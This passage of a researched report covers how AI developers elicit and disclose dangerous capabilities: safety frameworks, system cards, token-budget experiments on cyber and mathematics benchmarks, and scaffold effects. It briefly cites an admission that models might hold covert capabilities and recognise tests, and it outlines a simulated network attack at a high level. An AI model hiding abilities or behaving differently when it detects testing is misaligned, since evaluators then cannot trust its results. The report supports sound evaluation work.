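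Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every item would have scored 54%. The low scores partly reflect the standard, which the researchers adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power that have had decades to develop their practices. The adaptation followed an earlier proposal by one of the researchers, Siméon Campos, and his colleagues. The standard explains less of the gap between the companies' scores and 54%, because at least one AI company had already made each commitment counted in that figure.

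Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, the amount of risk it will accept, making this one of the weakest areas. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. This directly affects elicitation because a developer that hasn't said how much risk it accepts can't work out how large a safety margin it needs. METR's method also requires the developer to state a probability of catastrophe before it can turn a score into a threshold.

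Stelling and colleagues also found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for significant actions. OpenAI's elicitation rule is also somewhat loose. Its main text lists specific measures, but the summary of changes at the end of the framework describes a commitment to "consider a range of techniques". A company might satisfy the summary's wording by discussing fine-tuning and deciding against it.

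Loose wording matters more now that laws refer to these documents. According to Stelling and colleagues, California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, though what counts as a violation is still unclear. A promise to use "the best presently-available scaffolds" would be hard to enforce because a court would have to decide which scaffolds were best. A promise to spend at least a stated sum on each task would be easier to check, though a developer could also violate it more easily.

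In the European Union, developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing the code of practice. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets the code's criteria. METR (2025) wrote a sample framework with sections on qualified evaluation teams, adequate resources for evaluation, rigorous methods and the choice of suitable tests. OpenAI describes its *Frontier Governance Framework* as the public summary of the framework it maintains under the code, so the AI Office may see more detail about elicitation than the public does.

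Companies also revise their frameworks, and Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had become weaker without a clear justification. When a company doesn't list its changes, outsiders can't easily tell whether it has adapted a rule to new evidence or relaxed it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists changes to the company's policy, including new thresholds for the automation of AI research and for the development of novel biological and chemical weapons. Readers need this list to compare Anthropic's verdicts over time, because the same test result can lead to a different verdict after a threshold changes.

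Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that the scoring involves subjective judgement, that it records whether a commitment is present but not how good it is, and that written commitments may not match what a company does. A company that copied METR's procedure into its policy would score well even if it then ignored the procedure, and a company with excellent testers would score badly if its policy were vague.

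### What system cards disclosed in 2025

Readers have to consult system cards to find out what companies did with a particular model. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, examined three from spring 2025, for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They compared the chemical and biological tests in each with STREAM, a reporting standard that all three companies had helped to write but that came out after the reports. They chose these reports for being among the most detailed available, so the results probably make the industry's reporting at the time look better than it was.

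STREAM has 28 criteria. On elicitation, they cover which version of the model the developer tested, which safeguards were active, and what techniques the testers used. They also cover how many times the testers ran each test, how uncertain the result is, and what happened under alternative conditions. A capability curve would be one way to report the results under alternative conditions.

For most of the tests, two of the three researchers independently rated each criterion as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied, and noted the passages that supported each rating. All three then met to resolve disagreements, by majority vote in a few cases, and sent the results to the companies for comment. Because time was short, only one researcher did the initial assessment of the Gemini report, but all three reviewed it at the meeting.

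The amount of detail varied between companies and within a single report. OpenAI at least partially satisfied 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to one of its o3 tests, on laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for another, a set of long-form questions about biological risk. Anthropic reached at most 11 of 23 for any test, and Google DeepMind at most 5 of 19. When Reed and colleagues took the best rating that any test had received on each criterion, 16 of 23 were at least partially satisfied. (The smaller total is probably due to some of the 28 criteria being alternatives, such as those for human and automatic grading.)

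Some of the missing information would have been easy to add. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, which showed improvement but gave little idea of how dangerous the model was. Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts. The model did better than the experts on three of the six tests, and on the other three the difference may have been within the margin of error. The comparison is imperfect because the experts had answered a harder version of one test, on virology. OpenAI used an easier version of the same test without explaining how that might affect the result.

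No report even partially met the remaining seven criteria, including those that matter most for judging elicitation. None of the companies described its elicitation techniques in enough detail, although many system cards give some basic information. OpenAI wrote in the o3 report that evaluations represent a lower bound on a model's potential capabilities. Without details of the prompts, scaffold, sampling and inference compute, readers had little basis for guessing how far above that bound the model might be.

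The companies also failed to say what results would have changed their conclusions. A developer could state, for example, that scores above the expert average on two particular tests would have led it to rate the model as more dangerous. OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" for its tests in advance but had not published them. Anthropic gave a threshold for each test but did not say how it would combine the results into an overall judgment. Reed and colleagues accept that a company may have good reasons to weigh the evidence as a whole, and ask only that it publish in advance an indicative set of results that would change its conclusion, which it could later revise.

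OpenAI dated the second version of its framework 15 April 2025 and released the o3 report, the first system card under that version, the next day. In the framework, OpenAI promised to test with the best available scaffolds and a model that almost never refused. OpenAI stated in the report that o3 did not reach the High threshold in any area, but it did not give enough detail for readers to judge how well it had kept that promise. Its testers may still have done everything the framework required.

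All three reports are now well over a year old, and the comparison covers only one kind of test in one area of risk. Reed and colleagues had the impression that reporting was becoming more detailed. Anthropic's *Risk Report* of August 2026 is at least 80 pages long and acknowledges weaknesses in the company's argument. For instance, its models might have stronger covert capabilities than Anthropic believes, and they might recognise tests more often than it thinks. Readers can see from these admissions where the argument could fail, but to judge how likely that is, they would still need to know how the testers looked for hidden abilities.

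### Reasons for withholding detail

OpenAI reserves the right to shorten or redact what it publishes in order to protect safety or its intellectual property. Reed and colleagues suggest similar reasons for the omissions they found. Describing good elicitation techniques could help attackers or competitors. Sample questions could reveal dangerous information, or end up in the training data of later models and inflate their scores.

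These concerns justify some omissions better than others. A company that has built an unusually effective scaffold for cyberattacks has good reason to keep it private. But publishing the token cap, the number of attempts and whether the safeguards were on would help an attacker very little and would not reveal any test questions. Reed and colleagues point out that a developer can remove the name of a pathogen from a sample question, and that publishing one question carries much less risk of contamination than publishing a whole test.

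Where a detail really is sensitive, they propose that the developer show it to an independent third party, which would check that the elicitation followed good practice and publicly confirm it. STREAM gives credit for this in place of disclosure. The value of the confirmation depends on what the third party was allowed to examine. OpenAI has begun to admit outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research, but its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists their subjects as alignment, safeguards and monitoring. An assessor could report favourably on all three without checking whether the capability tests used a good scaffold or a large enough token budget.

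## Experiments that vary the compute budget

The token cap is one of the few elicitation choices that testers can vary while holding everything else fixed. McFadyen and colleagues varied it for 12 models and seven benchmarks, with caps between 5 million and 100 million tokens. They let runs continue much longer than most published evaluations allow, then worked out what each model would have scored at every smaller budget.

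In the main experiment, three Anthropic models (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three OpenAI models (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4) attempted five benchmarks. The procedure was the same as in the TerminalBench example, with five runs per task in each feedback condition. The researchers also used AISI's existing results on two cyber benchmarks. Ten models had attempted 71 capture-the-flag tasks, in which the solver breaks into a program or system to find a hidden string, and five had attempted The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network. AISI had run these tests in nearly the same way but always with oracle feedback, so the researchers excluded these results when comparing the two feedback conditions.

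To see what ordinary evaluations miss, the researchers needed to know how much compute those evaluations allow. But 42 of the 61 sources they checked, including system cards, leaderboards and benchmark papers, gave no token limit. TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro limit time or the number of turns instead, so the researchers estimated the equivalent in tokens from their own runs.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual token budget | Cap in the experiment | Average gain above the usual budget |
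|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| TerminalBench | 86 | 0.9–7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 | 0.5–16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |
| Capture-the-flag tasks | 71 | – | 50 million | – |
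| The Last Ones | 1 | – | 100 million | – |

Where the usual budget is a range, the gain starts from the upper end.

### How the curves work

For each run, the researchers recorded the best score s that it reached and the number of tokens κ that it had used when it first reached that score. On most benchmarks s is 1 if any submission was correct and 0 otherwise. The run's score at a budget of t tokens is then

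S(t) = s if κ ≤ t, and 0 otherwise

The capability curve is the average of S(t) over all runs. Suppose a model attempts one task five times and succeeds in three of the runs, after 1, 4 and 9 million tokens. The curve is zero below 1 million tokens, then rises to 20% at 1 million, 40% at 4 million and 60% at 9 million.

One long run gives a result for every smaller budget, which saves a lot of testing. This method assumes that a model with a smaller cap would have worked the same way until the cap stopped it, which may be wrong if the model can see how much of its budget is left. The curve of success against budget also cannot fall, because a run that has produced a correct answer still counts as a success even if the model later replaces that answer with a wrong one. These curves therefore can't show whether running longer makes the model's answers worse.

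To decide whether a curve had levelled off, the researchers measured its growth over the last doubling of the budget and converted this to points per tenfold increase:

g = (y(cap) − y(cap/2)) / log₁₀(2)

Here y is the score in percentage points. A curve counts as having plateaued if g is below 1, meaning the last doubling added less than 0.3 points. With few tasks, this classification can easily depend on chance. On FrontierMath, each model made 60 runs in each feedback condition, so a single late success adds 1.7 points, enough for the curve to count as still climbing.

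By this rule, all six models were still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens, and all ten were still improving on the capture-the-flag tasks at 50 million. On HealthBench, all six levelled off within 16,000 tokens.

### What ordinary budgets miss

The budgets in the table rose by very different amounts, so the small gains on software tasks don't show that extra compute hardly helps there. On Humanity's Last Exam the cap was 78 times the usual budget, while on TerminalBench it was less than 1.4 times the upper end of the usual range. Assuming each tenfold increase in budget adds the same number of points, the gain per tenfold increase is about 12 points on FrontierMath, 9 on TerminalBench, 6 on Humanity's Last Exam, 1 on SWE-Bench Pro and 0.1 on HealthBench. The TerminalBench figure is rough because it extrapolates from a small increase, but it suggests that extra compute helps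 about as much there as on FrontierMath.

The upper end of the TerminalBench range is also high for most tasks, because it corresponds to the leaderboard's longest time limit, 3.3 hours, while the median limit is 15 minutes. A tester who follows the leaderboard will therefore have a budget closer to 1 million tokens on most tasks. This largely explains why AISI reported a much bigger effect in its July 2026 post on the same research. In that post, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25% on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro.

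AISI's percentages are also probably relative to the starting score, rather than percentage points. AISI reports an improvement of about 22% on Humanity's Last Exam between 1 million and 5 million tokens, but McFadyen and colleagues found a gain of only 11.9 points over the wider range from 64,000 to 5 million. If AISI's figures are relative, a benchmark on which models end at 66% would have started at about 53%, a rise of 13 points.

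The FrontierMath gain is the least certain of the large ones. It comes from 12 tasks, each worth 8.3 points, and the researchers report an average of 11.7 points with a margin of 11.0. They also note that the newer models' training data may have included some of the public problems. The flat curve on HealthBench may mean that medical answers depend on knowledge that a model can't gain by working longer, but it may also reflect the scaffold or the grading.

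### Resubmission and feedback

McFadyen and colleagues also credited a run if any of its submissions was correct, at small budgets as well as large ones, whereas published evaluations that state a limit on submissions allow one per run. The table does not capture this difference. The gain from counting the best submission instead of the first, measured separately, was largest on Humanity's Last Exam, at 17.3 points. It was about 14 points on both SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench, 10.4 on TerminalBench and 6.4 on FrontierMath. On SWE-Bench Pro, a second and third submission raised the score far more than the 14 million tokens added to the top of the usual budget.

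Oracle feedback made the largest difference on Humanity's Last Exam, where resubmission added 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 without. On SWE-Bench Pro, resubmission added 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without. On the other three benchmarks, feedback had no statistically significant effect on whether a run eventually succeeded. A programmer with good unit tests has something close to oracle feedback. But someone who asks a model a hard question about ancient languages usually can't tell whether the answer is right, so the 25.2 points overstate what that person could gain from resubmission.

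Even without feedback, an ordinary user gets the full gain only if the model keeps its best answer. Someone who took the last submission would get nearly all of the 12.7-point gain on SWE-Bench Pro but only part of the gain on HealthBench.

Submitting many answers also gives a faulty grader many chances to accept a wrong one. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, graded the answers to Humanity's Last Exam, and the researchers checked a sample of its decisions with two stronger models. In that sample, GPT-4o-mini accepted 1 of 2,186 wrong answers but rejected 12% of the right ones, so the reported scores on that benchmark are more likely to be too low than too high.

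### One long run or ten short ones

To compare serial with parallel compute, McFadyen and colleagues cut their existing runs short at a tenth of the budget and counted a task as solved if any of ten such runs had succeeded by then. At each benchmark's cap, the average success rate changed as follows:

| Benchmark | One long run | Ten short runs |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% |
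| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% |
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% |

The HealthBench gain is doubtful. For this comparison the team converted the benchmark's graded scores into passes and failures, using the median score of 0.38 as the threshold, and the grader was noisy. In a check against two stronger models, it scored 17% of submissions more than 0.2 too high and 18% more than 0.2 too low. McFadyen and colleagues argue that such errors cancel out on average, but they don't when one pass in ten attempts is enough, because a score that is too high can produce that pass and a score that is too low on another attempt doesn't undo it.

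Splitting a token budget across several runs helps only when each run still has enough tokens to make progress. On Humanity's Last Exam, where a run can consist of a few short answers, ten runs overtook one at a total of about 219,000 tokens. They did so between 5 and 10 million tokens on TerminalBench and between 23 and 30 million on SWE-Bench Pro, because the model first has to explore a computer system or a large body of code. On a difficult software task, ten short attempts may therefore produce a lower score than one long attempt.

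On all five benchmarks, newer models gained less than older ones from splitting the compute budget into short runs. The three newest models did worse on FrontierMath with ten short runs than with one long one. A protocol built on many short attempts will therefore favour older models in comparisons between generations.

Other evidence suggests that single runs eventually lose their advantage. In *When Agents Slow Down* (2026), agents' solutions to open-ended tasks improved quickly at first and then more slowly as they used more tokens, until independent fresh attempts would have given better results for the same number of tokens. Human contestants in past competitions improved at an increasing rate. A note by METR (2026) similarly assumes that, on most current tasks, agents' scores flatten sooner than people's as spending rises.

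Giving a model more fresh attempts also has limits. In October 2025 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, examined 32 runs of GPT-5 on FrontierMath. It concluded in *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* that another 100 attempts would not uncover many more problems that GPT-5 could solve. Better models have since extended the range of solvable problems. McFadyen and colleagues found that reach, the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two runs, rose with newer models on all six benchmarks where they could measure it, and rose most on FrontierMath.

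### Longer runs that do worse

More compute can lower a model's score, an effect researchers call inverse scaling. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) gives a small example. In its case study, an agent estimated redshift, the stretching of light from distant galaxies, and was scored on a scale where 1 is perfect and anything below 0 is worse than always guessing the average. When the agent had no extra information about the task, a longer budget lowered its score from −0.43 to −0.71, apparently because the agent pursued a wrong approach further. When the agent had a description of the interface, a longer budget raised its score from −0.61 to −0.38. With the full protocol, the budget made no difference because every run matched the reference result.

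This is only one task, and all four of those scores are poor. But it shows why a tester shouldn't assume that the largest budget gives the highest score, especially when the agent can't tell whether it is on the right track. This is consistent with AISI's explanation that more compute seems to help most in code, cyber and mathematics, where an agent can run a program or try an attack and see whether it worked.

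Inverse scaling matters less when estimating what an attacker could achieve. An attacker who can recognise success will stop there, so crediting the best point in the run represents the attack fairly well. But a doctor or an ordinary user who reads only the final answer is harmed when extra work makes that answer worse, and a curve that credits the best point so far won't show this because it cannot fall.

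### Larger budgets on cyber tasks

AISI published its cyber results, *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, in March 2026, before the larger study. AISI and the security company Irregular each ran some of their private tests on models released in November 2025 and on earlier models. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Both condensed the earlier history when it grew too long.

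Older models gained from the larger budgets, but newer ones gained more and could productively use 10 to 50 times the usual budget. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and 30% at 50 million, or about 5 points per doubling. If a developer's capability threshold lay between those two rates, the model would fall below it at the smaller budget and above it at the larger one.

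The two organisations could not separate the models' contribution from the scaffolds' with any precision, and their samples were too small to estimate exact success rates. They also cited METR results suggesting that performance on some software tasks may not keep improving at high budgets.

In The Last Ones, a 32-step task, the attacker must break into a simulated company network, steal credentials, move from machine to machine and then extract data from a protected database. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model AISI tested completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens, so a tester with a cap of 10 million would have recorded no completions. The count of completed steps would still have shown progress.

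Three of the five models were still getting further at 100 million tokens. The other two had levelled off, probably for opposite reasons. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest, seemed to have reached the limit of its ability early in the attack. Claude Mythos Preview, the newest, was already completing most of the steps on average, so a plateau alone doesn't show that a model is weak.

### How tokens grow with human time

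AISI's explanation for the late successes is that tasks which take people longer also take agents more tokens. To test this, it found the smallest number of tokens with which any agent had solved each task, and compared this with the time a skilled person would need. The data covered 78 of its own cyber tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks. The relationship was a power law,

tokens = c × (human time)^b

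with an exponent b of roughly 0.7 to 1.0. If b is 1, a task that takes a person ten times as long needs ten times the tokens. If b is 0.7, it needs five times as many.

AISI gives rounded examples of thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour-long one and billions for week-long work. These imply an exponent higher than b = 1. An hour is 60 times as long as a minute, so with b = 1 the hour-long task would need 60 times the tokens, but in AISI's examples it needs about 1,000 times as many. That implies an exponent of about 1.7. The increase from an hour to a 40-hour week is also about 1,000-fold, which implies an exponent of about 1.9.

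The fitted figure may be too low for longer tasks. It uses only successful runs, and a token cap removes the successes that would have used the most tokens, which would mostly be on long tasks. Another possible explanation is that the examples describe typical runs, whereas the fit uses the runs that needed the fewest tokens. AISI had not yet published the full analysis when it wrote the post, so it is hard to tell which explanation is right.

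Separate measurements also leave the exponent uncertain. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) compared tokens with the times of fast human solvers on mathematical programming puzzles and found an exponent of 0.64 for GPT-5.4. That fit included only puzzles that the model solved at least half the time. *Think Fast* (2026) compared the time horizons of different models with the number of reasoning tokens that matching questions require. It found that a tenfold increase in human time went with about 15 times as many tokens, an exponent of roughly 1.2.

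The estimated token budget for a long task depends heavily on the exponent b. If an hour-long task needs 1 million tokens, a 40-hour task needs about 13 million with b = 0.7, 40 million with b = 1 and 530 million with b = 1.7. There is good evidence from software and cyber tasks that longer tasks need more tokens, but testers can't yet use the formula to set a budget for work that takes weeks.

### How budgets change trends

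If longer tasks need more tokens, a fixed token cap lowers time horizons, most of all for the models that could otherwise complete the longest tasks. On AISI's cyber tasks, raising the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the leading models' 80% time horizon from 2 hours to 14 hours, and that of one somewhat weaker recent model from about 40 minutes to 4 hours.

The budget also affects how fast AI seems to be improving. For models released over the past year, AISI found that the trend in horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. As an illustration, take a hypothetical best model from a year ago with a horizon of 30 minutes at the small budget and 1.5 hours at the large one. If today's best model has horizons of 2 hours and 14 hours, the horizon doubled twice in a year at the small budget and about 3.2 times at the large one, which is the same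 difference in trend that AISI found.

AISI had earlier estimated that horizons on these tasks doubled every 4.7 months at the smaller budget. Dividing 4.7 by 1.6 to get a doubling time of about three months would be a mistake, because the 4.7 months describe the period since late 2024, while the 60% compares two trends over the past year only. The result would be wrong if progress at the smaller budget was faster or slower in that year than over the whole period.

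The trend is steeper partly because newer models make better use of long runs. On FrontierMath, TerminalBench and the capture-the-flag tasks, newer models gained more from each tenfold increase in tokens once they had begun to solve tasks. McFadyen and colleagues found little sign of this on the other benchmarks they tested for it. Newer models do better on average, but AISI reports that they do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark.

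Both trends can be accurate, each for attackers with a different amount to spend. As tokens get cheaper, an attacker can buy more of them with the same money, so progress could be faster at a fixed price than at a fixed number of tokens.

### Billions of tokens and hundreds of dollars

Some recent benchmarks allow far more than AISI's largest cap. In MirrorCode, which Adamczewski, Owen and Rein developed at Epoch AI together with METR, a model must rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the hardest of the benchmark's 25 programs would take an engineer without AI weeks to months. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 spent 14 hours and $251 completing one task that Epoch AI and METR estimate would take a human 2 to 17 weeks.

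Most attempts in the original experiments had a budget of 1 billion tokens. The leaderboard that Adamczewski and his colleagues now maintain allows 10 billion tokens and seven days per attempt. The time limit can matter as much as the token limit. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* describes a $2,600 attempt that would have exceeded the seven-day limit. Software benchmarks often cap spending at $1 to $10 per task, which would not have covered even the successful attempt that cost $251.

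MirrorCode scores may partly reflect memory, because the models have probably seen the original programs in training. Epoch AI screened for this and found that models succeeded on some programs they showed no sign of having memorised and failed on some they had memorised. It could not rule out that memorisation had some effect on the scores.

FrontierMath Erdős is a set of 68 conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Nobody had settled any of them when Epoch AI created the benchmark in August 2026, so at first models could not have memorised the solutions. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five models one attempt at each conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. The models had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language in which a computer can check a proof. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra settled two, and the other four models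 settled none.

Even this fixed budget was hard to apply. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so the software calculated its spending using an older model's prices, which were about half as high. Astra's failed attempts actually cost $545–572 each. Adamczewski and Bloom corrected the score by removing a third solution, which had cost $405. But the software also showed Astra its remaining budget, and displayed about $140 when Astra had actually spent $300. Astra might have worked differently if it had been shown the true figure. Any curve built by cutting long runs short has the same problem.

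The researchers made further attempts with Astra, many with larger budgets or different settings. Across all attempts, the model settled five of the 68 conjectures at a total cost of over $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the benchmark run. It settled two conjectures on every attempt (six attempts at one and four at the other), a third in two of four attempts, and the remaining two in one of three attempts each. Another 172 attempts, spread over 56 other conjectures, settled none of them.

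Spending $20,000 produced two solutions, an average of $10,000 each, while spending $220,000 produced five, an average of $44,000 each. Because the budgets, the number of attempts and the agent's settings all changed at once, we can't tell from these results whether larger budgets or repeated attempts led to the additional solutions. Epoch AI warns in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) that the five solutions are not a benchmark score and that Astra's score is still 3%.

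That score soon became a poor measure of what AI could do on these problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that by 29 October 2026, mathematicians and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68, many of them in OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs that month. Since that work did not follow the benchmark's rules, nobody can say how much of the difference came from compute and how much from a better model or more human help.

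### Choosing a budget that testers can afford

Large budgets are easier to afford for a single run than for a whole evaluation. At AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, cyber runs cost about $10 on average and at most $60. At that average, five runs at each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,500 for one model. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that one project spent about $40,000 on 21,730 agent runs across nine models and nine benchmarks, or less than $2 a run. At $300 a run, the same project would have cost over $6 million.

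Irregular proposes choosing the budget by cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. Suppose ten runs capped at $2 produce one success, ten capped at $10 produce six, and ten capped at $20 also produce six. If every run uses its full budget, the cost per success is $20, then about $17, then about $33. Irregular and AISI found that cost per success also fell and then rose on their own difficult tasks, and they suggest testing near the lowest point. Testing there gives a good estimate of what a success costs, but it can miss tasks that a model solves only rarely or late in a run, which may be the ones that matter most for a safety decision.

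Evaluators can also end hopeless runs early. *EarlyEval* (2026) trains classifiers on the records of other agents to predict whether a run will succeed, and stops the run when confidence in the prediction is high enough. On three benchmarks, this reduced token use while keeping success rates and rankings close to those of full runs, even for agents the classifiers had not seen. However, a new model may recover from a position in which all earlier agents failed, and a classifier trained on those agents could stop the run before the late success that the large budget was meant to reveal.

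AISI's tool, optstop, instead reduces the number of repeated runs. It keeps testing where the result is uncertain and stops when the estimate is precise enough or no longer changes. It uses a statistical model that combines information across tasks while allowing them to differ in difficulty. When the estimated success rate falls below 1%, it requires more data before stopping, because a dangerous-capability test may be designed to detect a single rare success. It also records the reason for every decision to stop.

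In *Knowing When to Stop*, Pilditch tested the tool on a 200-item evaluation with ten planned repeats of each item, or 2,000 runs. Across nine settings, the tool removed between 57% and 97% of the planned runs, and the overall conclusions matched those of the full evaluation. The savings would be smaller for a test with fewer planned repeats. AISI used public mathematics and science benchmarks such as MATH and GPQA Diamond, so the results don't show how the tool performs on cyber tasks that run for tens of millions of tokens.

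The optstop tool sets how many runs to make, but the tester still has to choose the compute cap for each run. If the cap is too low, optstop will give a precise estimate of the wrong quantity. AISI is therefore also trying to define a "minimum informative budget", the smallest budget at which a model's reach stops rising with more compute.

That budget will probably change with every generation of models. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while most of the later ones were still improving at larger budgets, so a cap that was high enough for GPT-5 could be too low for its successors. To check, testers would have to run at least some tasks well above the minimum budget they expect to need. AISI hopes to forecast results at high budgets from runs at lower ones, and the steady gain per doubling on its cyber tasks gives it a trend to extrapolate. The Last Ones would be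 hard to forecast this way, because no run below 30 million tokens completed the attack.

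## Experiments that vary the scaffold, tools and prompts

Two testers can give a model the same tasks and token budget and still report very different scores because they use different scaffolds. In each cycle, a scaffold assembles the model's input, runs any tool the model calls, adds the output to the history, shortens the history if it is too long, and either continues or stops. A fault in any of these steps can make a capable model fail.

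### How a scaffold can cause failures

At each step, a model can use only what the scaffold shows it. Many models write private reasoning before they act, and some scaffolds discard that reasoning after each action. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), this happened to GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again before every move.

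Missing or badly built tools can also make an agent perform poorly. In a 2024 study, METR found that an agent based on LangChain, an open-source toolkit, did very poorly until METR added code to shorten long outputs and stop commands that ran too long.

When a run outgrows the model's text limit, many scaffolds delete the oldest part. *When the Harness Decides Success* (Lencevicius, 2026) tested when this matters. In each episode, a model learned a fact early on and later needed it to choose among ten options. After the scaffold deleted the fact, a small OpenAI model succeeded in all 200 episodes if it could look the fact up again, but in only 15 of 200, close to chance, if it could not. A small Anthropic model that could not look the fact up succeeded in none of its 200 episodes, because it did not guess. Adding a sentence to the prompt inviting the OpenAI model to repeat anything it wanted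 to remember raised its success rate to 28.5%.

These experiments used artificial tasks and low-cost models, but the distinction probably applies more widely. An agent fixing software can reopen a file, while one that has worked out the rules of a game may have to play again to recover them.

The stopping rule can cause failures too. A scaffold with a 50-message cap ends the run at the fiftieth message, even if the model is one command away from the answer. A second model that checks the work may accept a wrong answer or reject a right one.

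### Three scaffolds on the same questions

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compares three scaffolds on GAIA, a benchmark of assistant tasks that involve web research, reading files and multi-step reasoning. In ReAct, the simplest, the model alternates between reasoning and using tools. In planner-then-executor, the model writes a plan without tools, then follows it in a fresh conversation. In Planner-Actor-Rater, the model plans, acts and judges the answer, then returns to planning if the answer isn't good enough.

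Five models attempted 53 Level 1 questions and 86 harder Level 2 questions, trying each question three times with every scaffold. The table shows accuracy at Level 2 and the gap in percentage points between the best and worst scaffold at each level.

| Model | ReAct | Planner-Actor-Rater | Planner-then-executor | Gap, Level 2 | Gap, Level 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4% | 50.7% | 24.5% | 26.2 | 25.0 |
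| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3% | 74.4% | 71.0% | 22.1 | 13.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8% | 83.7% | 82.4% | 27.9 | 2.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 69.4% | 75.2% | 86.0% | 16.7 | 5.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4% | 77.9% | 82.2% | 5.8 | 3.8 |

These figures exclude 314 attempts by Claude models that ended because of a software fault. The testing software had shortened the conversation history, removing some web addresses, and Anthropic's web tool returned an error because an address was no longer there. If those attempts count as failures, Opus's gap at Level 2 falls from 28 points to 14. The true gap is probably between the two, since the fault affected long attempts, which may have been on harder questions than average.

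Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on the scaffold. Among the Claude models, this held at Level 1, where the gap shrank from 25 points for Haiku to 3 for Opus. But at Level 2 Opus had the largest gap of all, and Starace concludes that the elicitation gap will not necessarily shrink as models improve.

The Level 2 result is weaker support for this than it looks, because ReAct also had different tools. It had a web browser instead of web search, and no text editor. The other two scaffolds, planner-then-executor and Planner-Actor-Rater, shared the same tools. Their Level 2 scores differed by 26 points for Haiku (planner-then-executor was worse), 3.5 for Sonnet and 1.3 for Opus. The more capable Claude models were therefore much less sensitive to how the scaffold organised the work, and much of Opus's 28-point gap may come from the tools. Gemini is a counterexample,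 since it scored 11 points higher with planner-then-executor than with Planner-Actor-Rater.

Starace also left the models' reasoning modes off to save money. A scaffold that makes a model plan may help less when the model already reasons at length before acting, so the gaps could differ in normal use.

Extra computation does not explain why the structured scaffolds did better. At Level 2, ReAct produced more text than they did and averaged 22 tool calls per attempt, compared with 8.8 for Planner-Actor-Rater and 6.4 for planner-then-executor. The cost per correct answer at Level 2 was lowest for Gemini with planner-then-executor, at $0.23, and this was also the most accurate combination. It was highest for Sonnet with Planner-Actor-Rater, at $1.20 ($0.97 without the faulty attempts). These costs are approximate because Starace calculated them from logged tokens, not bills.

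### The 30-point gap on software tasks

Starace compares the 28-point gap with an earlier one of about 30 points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems checked by people. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, the source of the earlier figure, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a command line, Python and a file editor, with a limit of 50 messages and 2 million tokens. It solved around 33% of the problems. The best public scaffold known to use the same model solved 62.2%.

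The two results came from different teams, whose setups differed in several ways. According to Pimpale and colleagues, the best scaffolds typically gave models more tools or more inference compute, and often had separate prompts for finding the bug, writing tests and retrying. The 29 points therefore reflect all the differences between the setups, not the scaffold's design alone.

The combination of scaffold, tools and prompts made a large difference to forecasts. Extrapolating from results with a simple scaffold, Pimpale and colleagues expected models to reach 90% on SWE-bench Verified in January 2028. When they included the best public results, the forecast moved to around March 2026.

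The gap between weak and strong elicitation was much smaller on Cybench, a set of computer-security tasks, than on SWE-bench Verified. The forecasts for January 2026 were 55% and 66% on Cybench, compared with 54% and 87% on SWE-bench Verified. Pimpale and colleagues think this was because people had put far less effort into Cybench. A small gap between the available scaffolds may therefore mean only that little effort has gone into building better ones.

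### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

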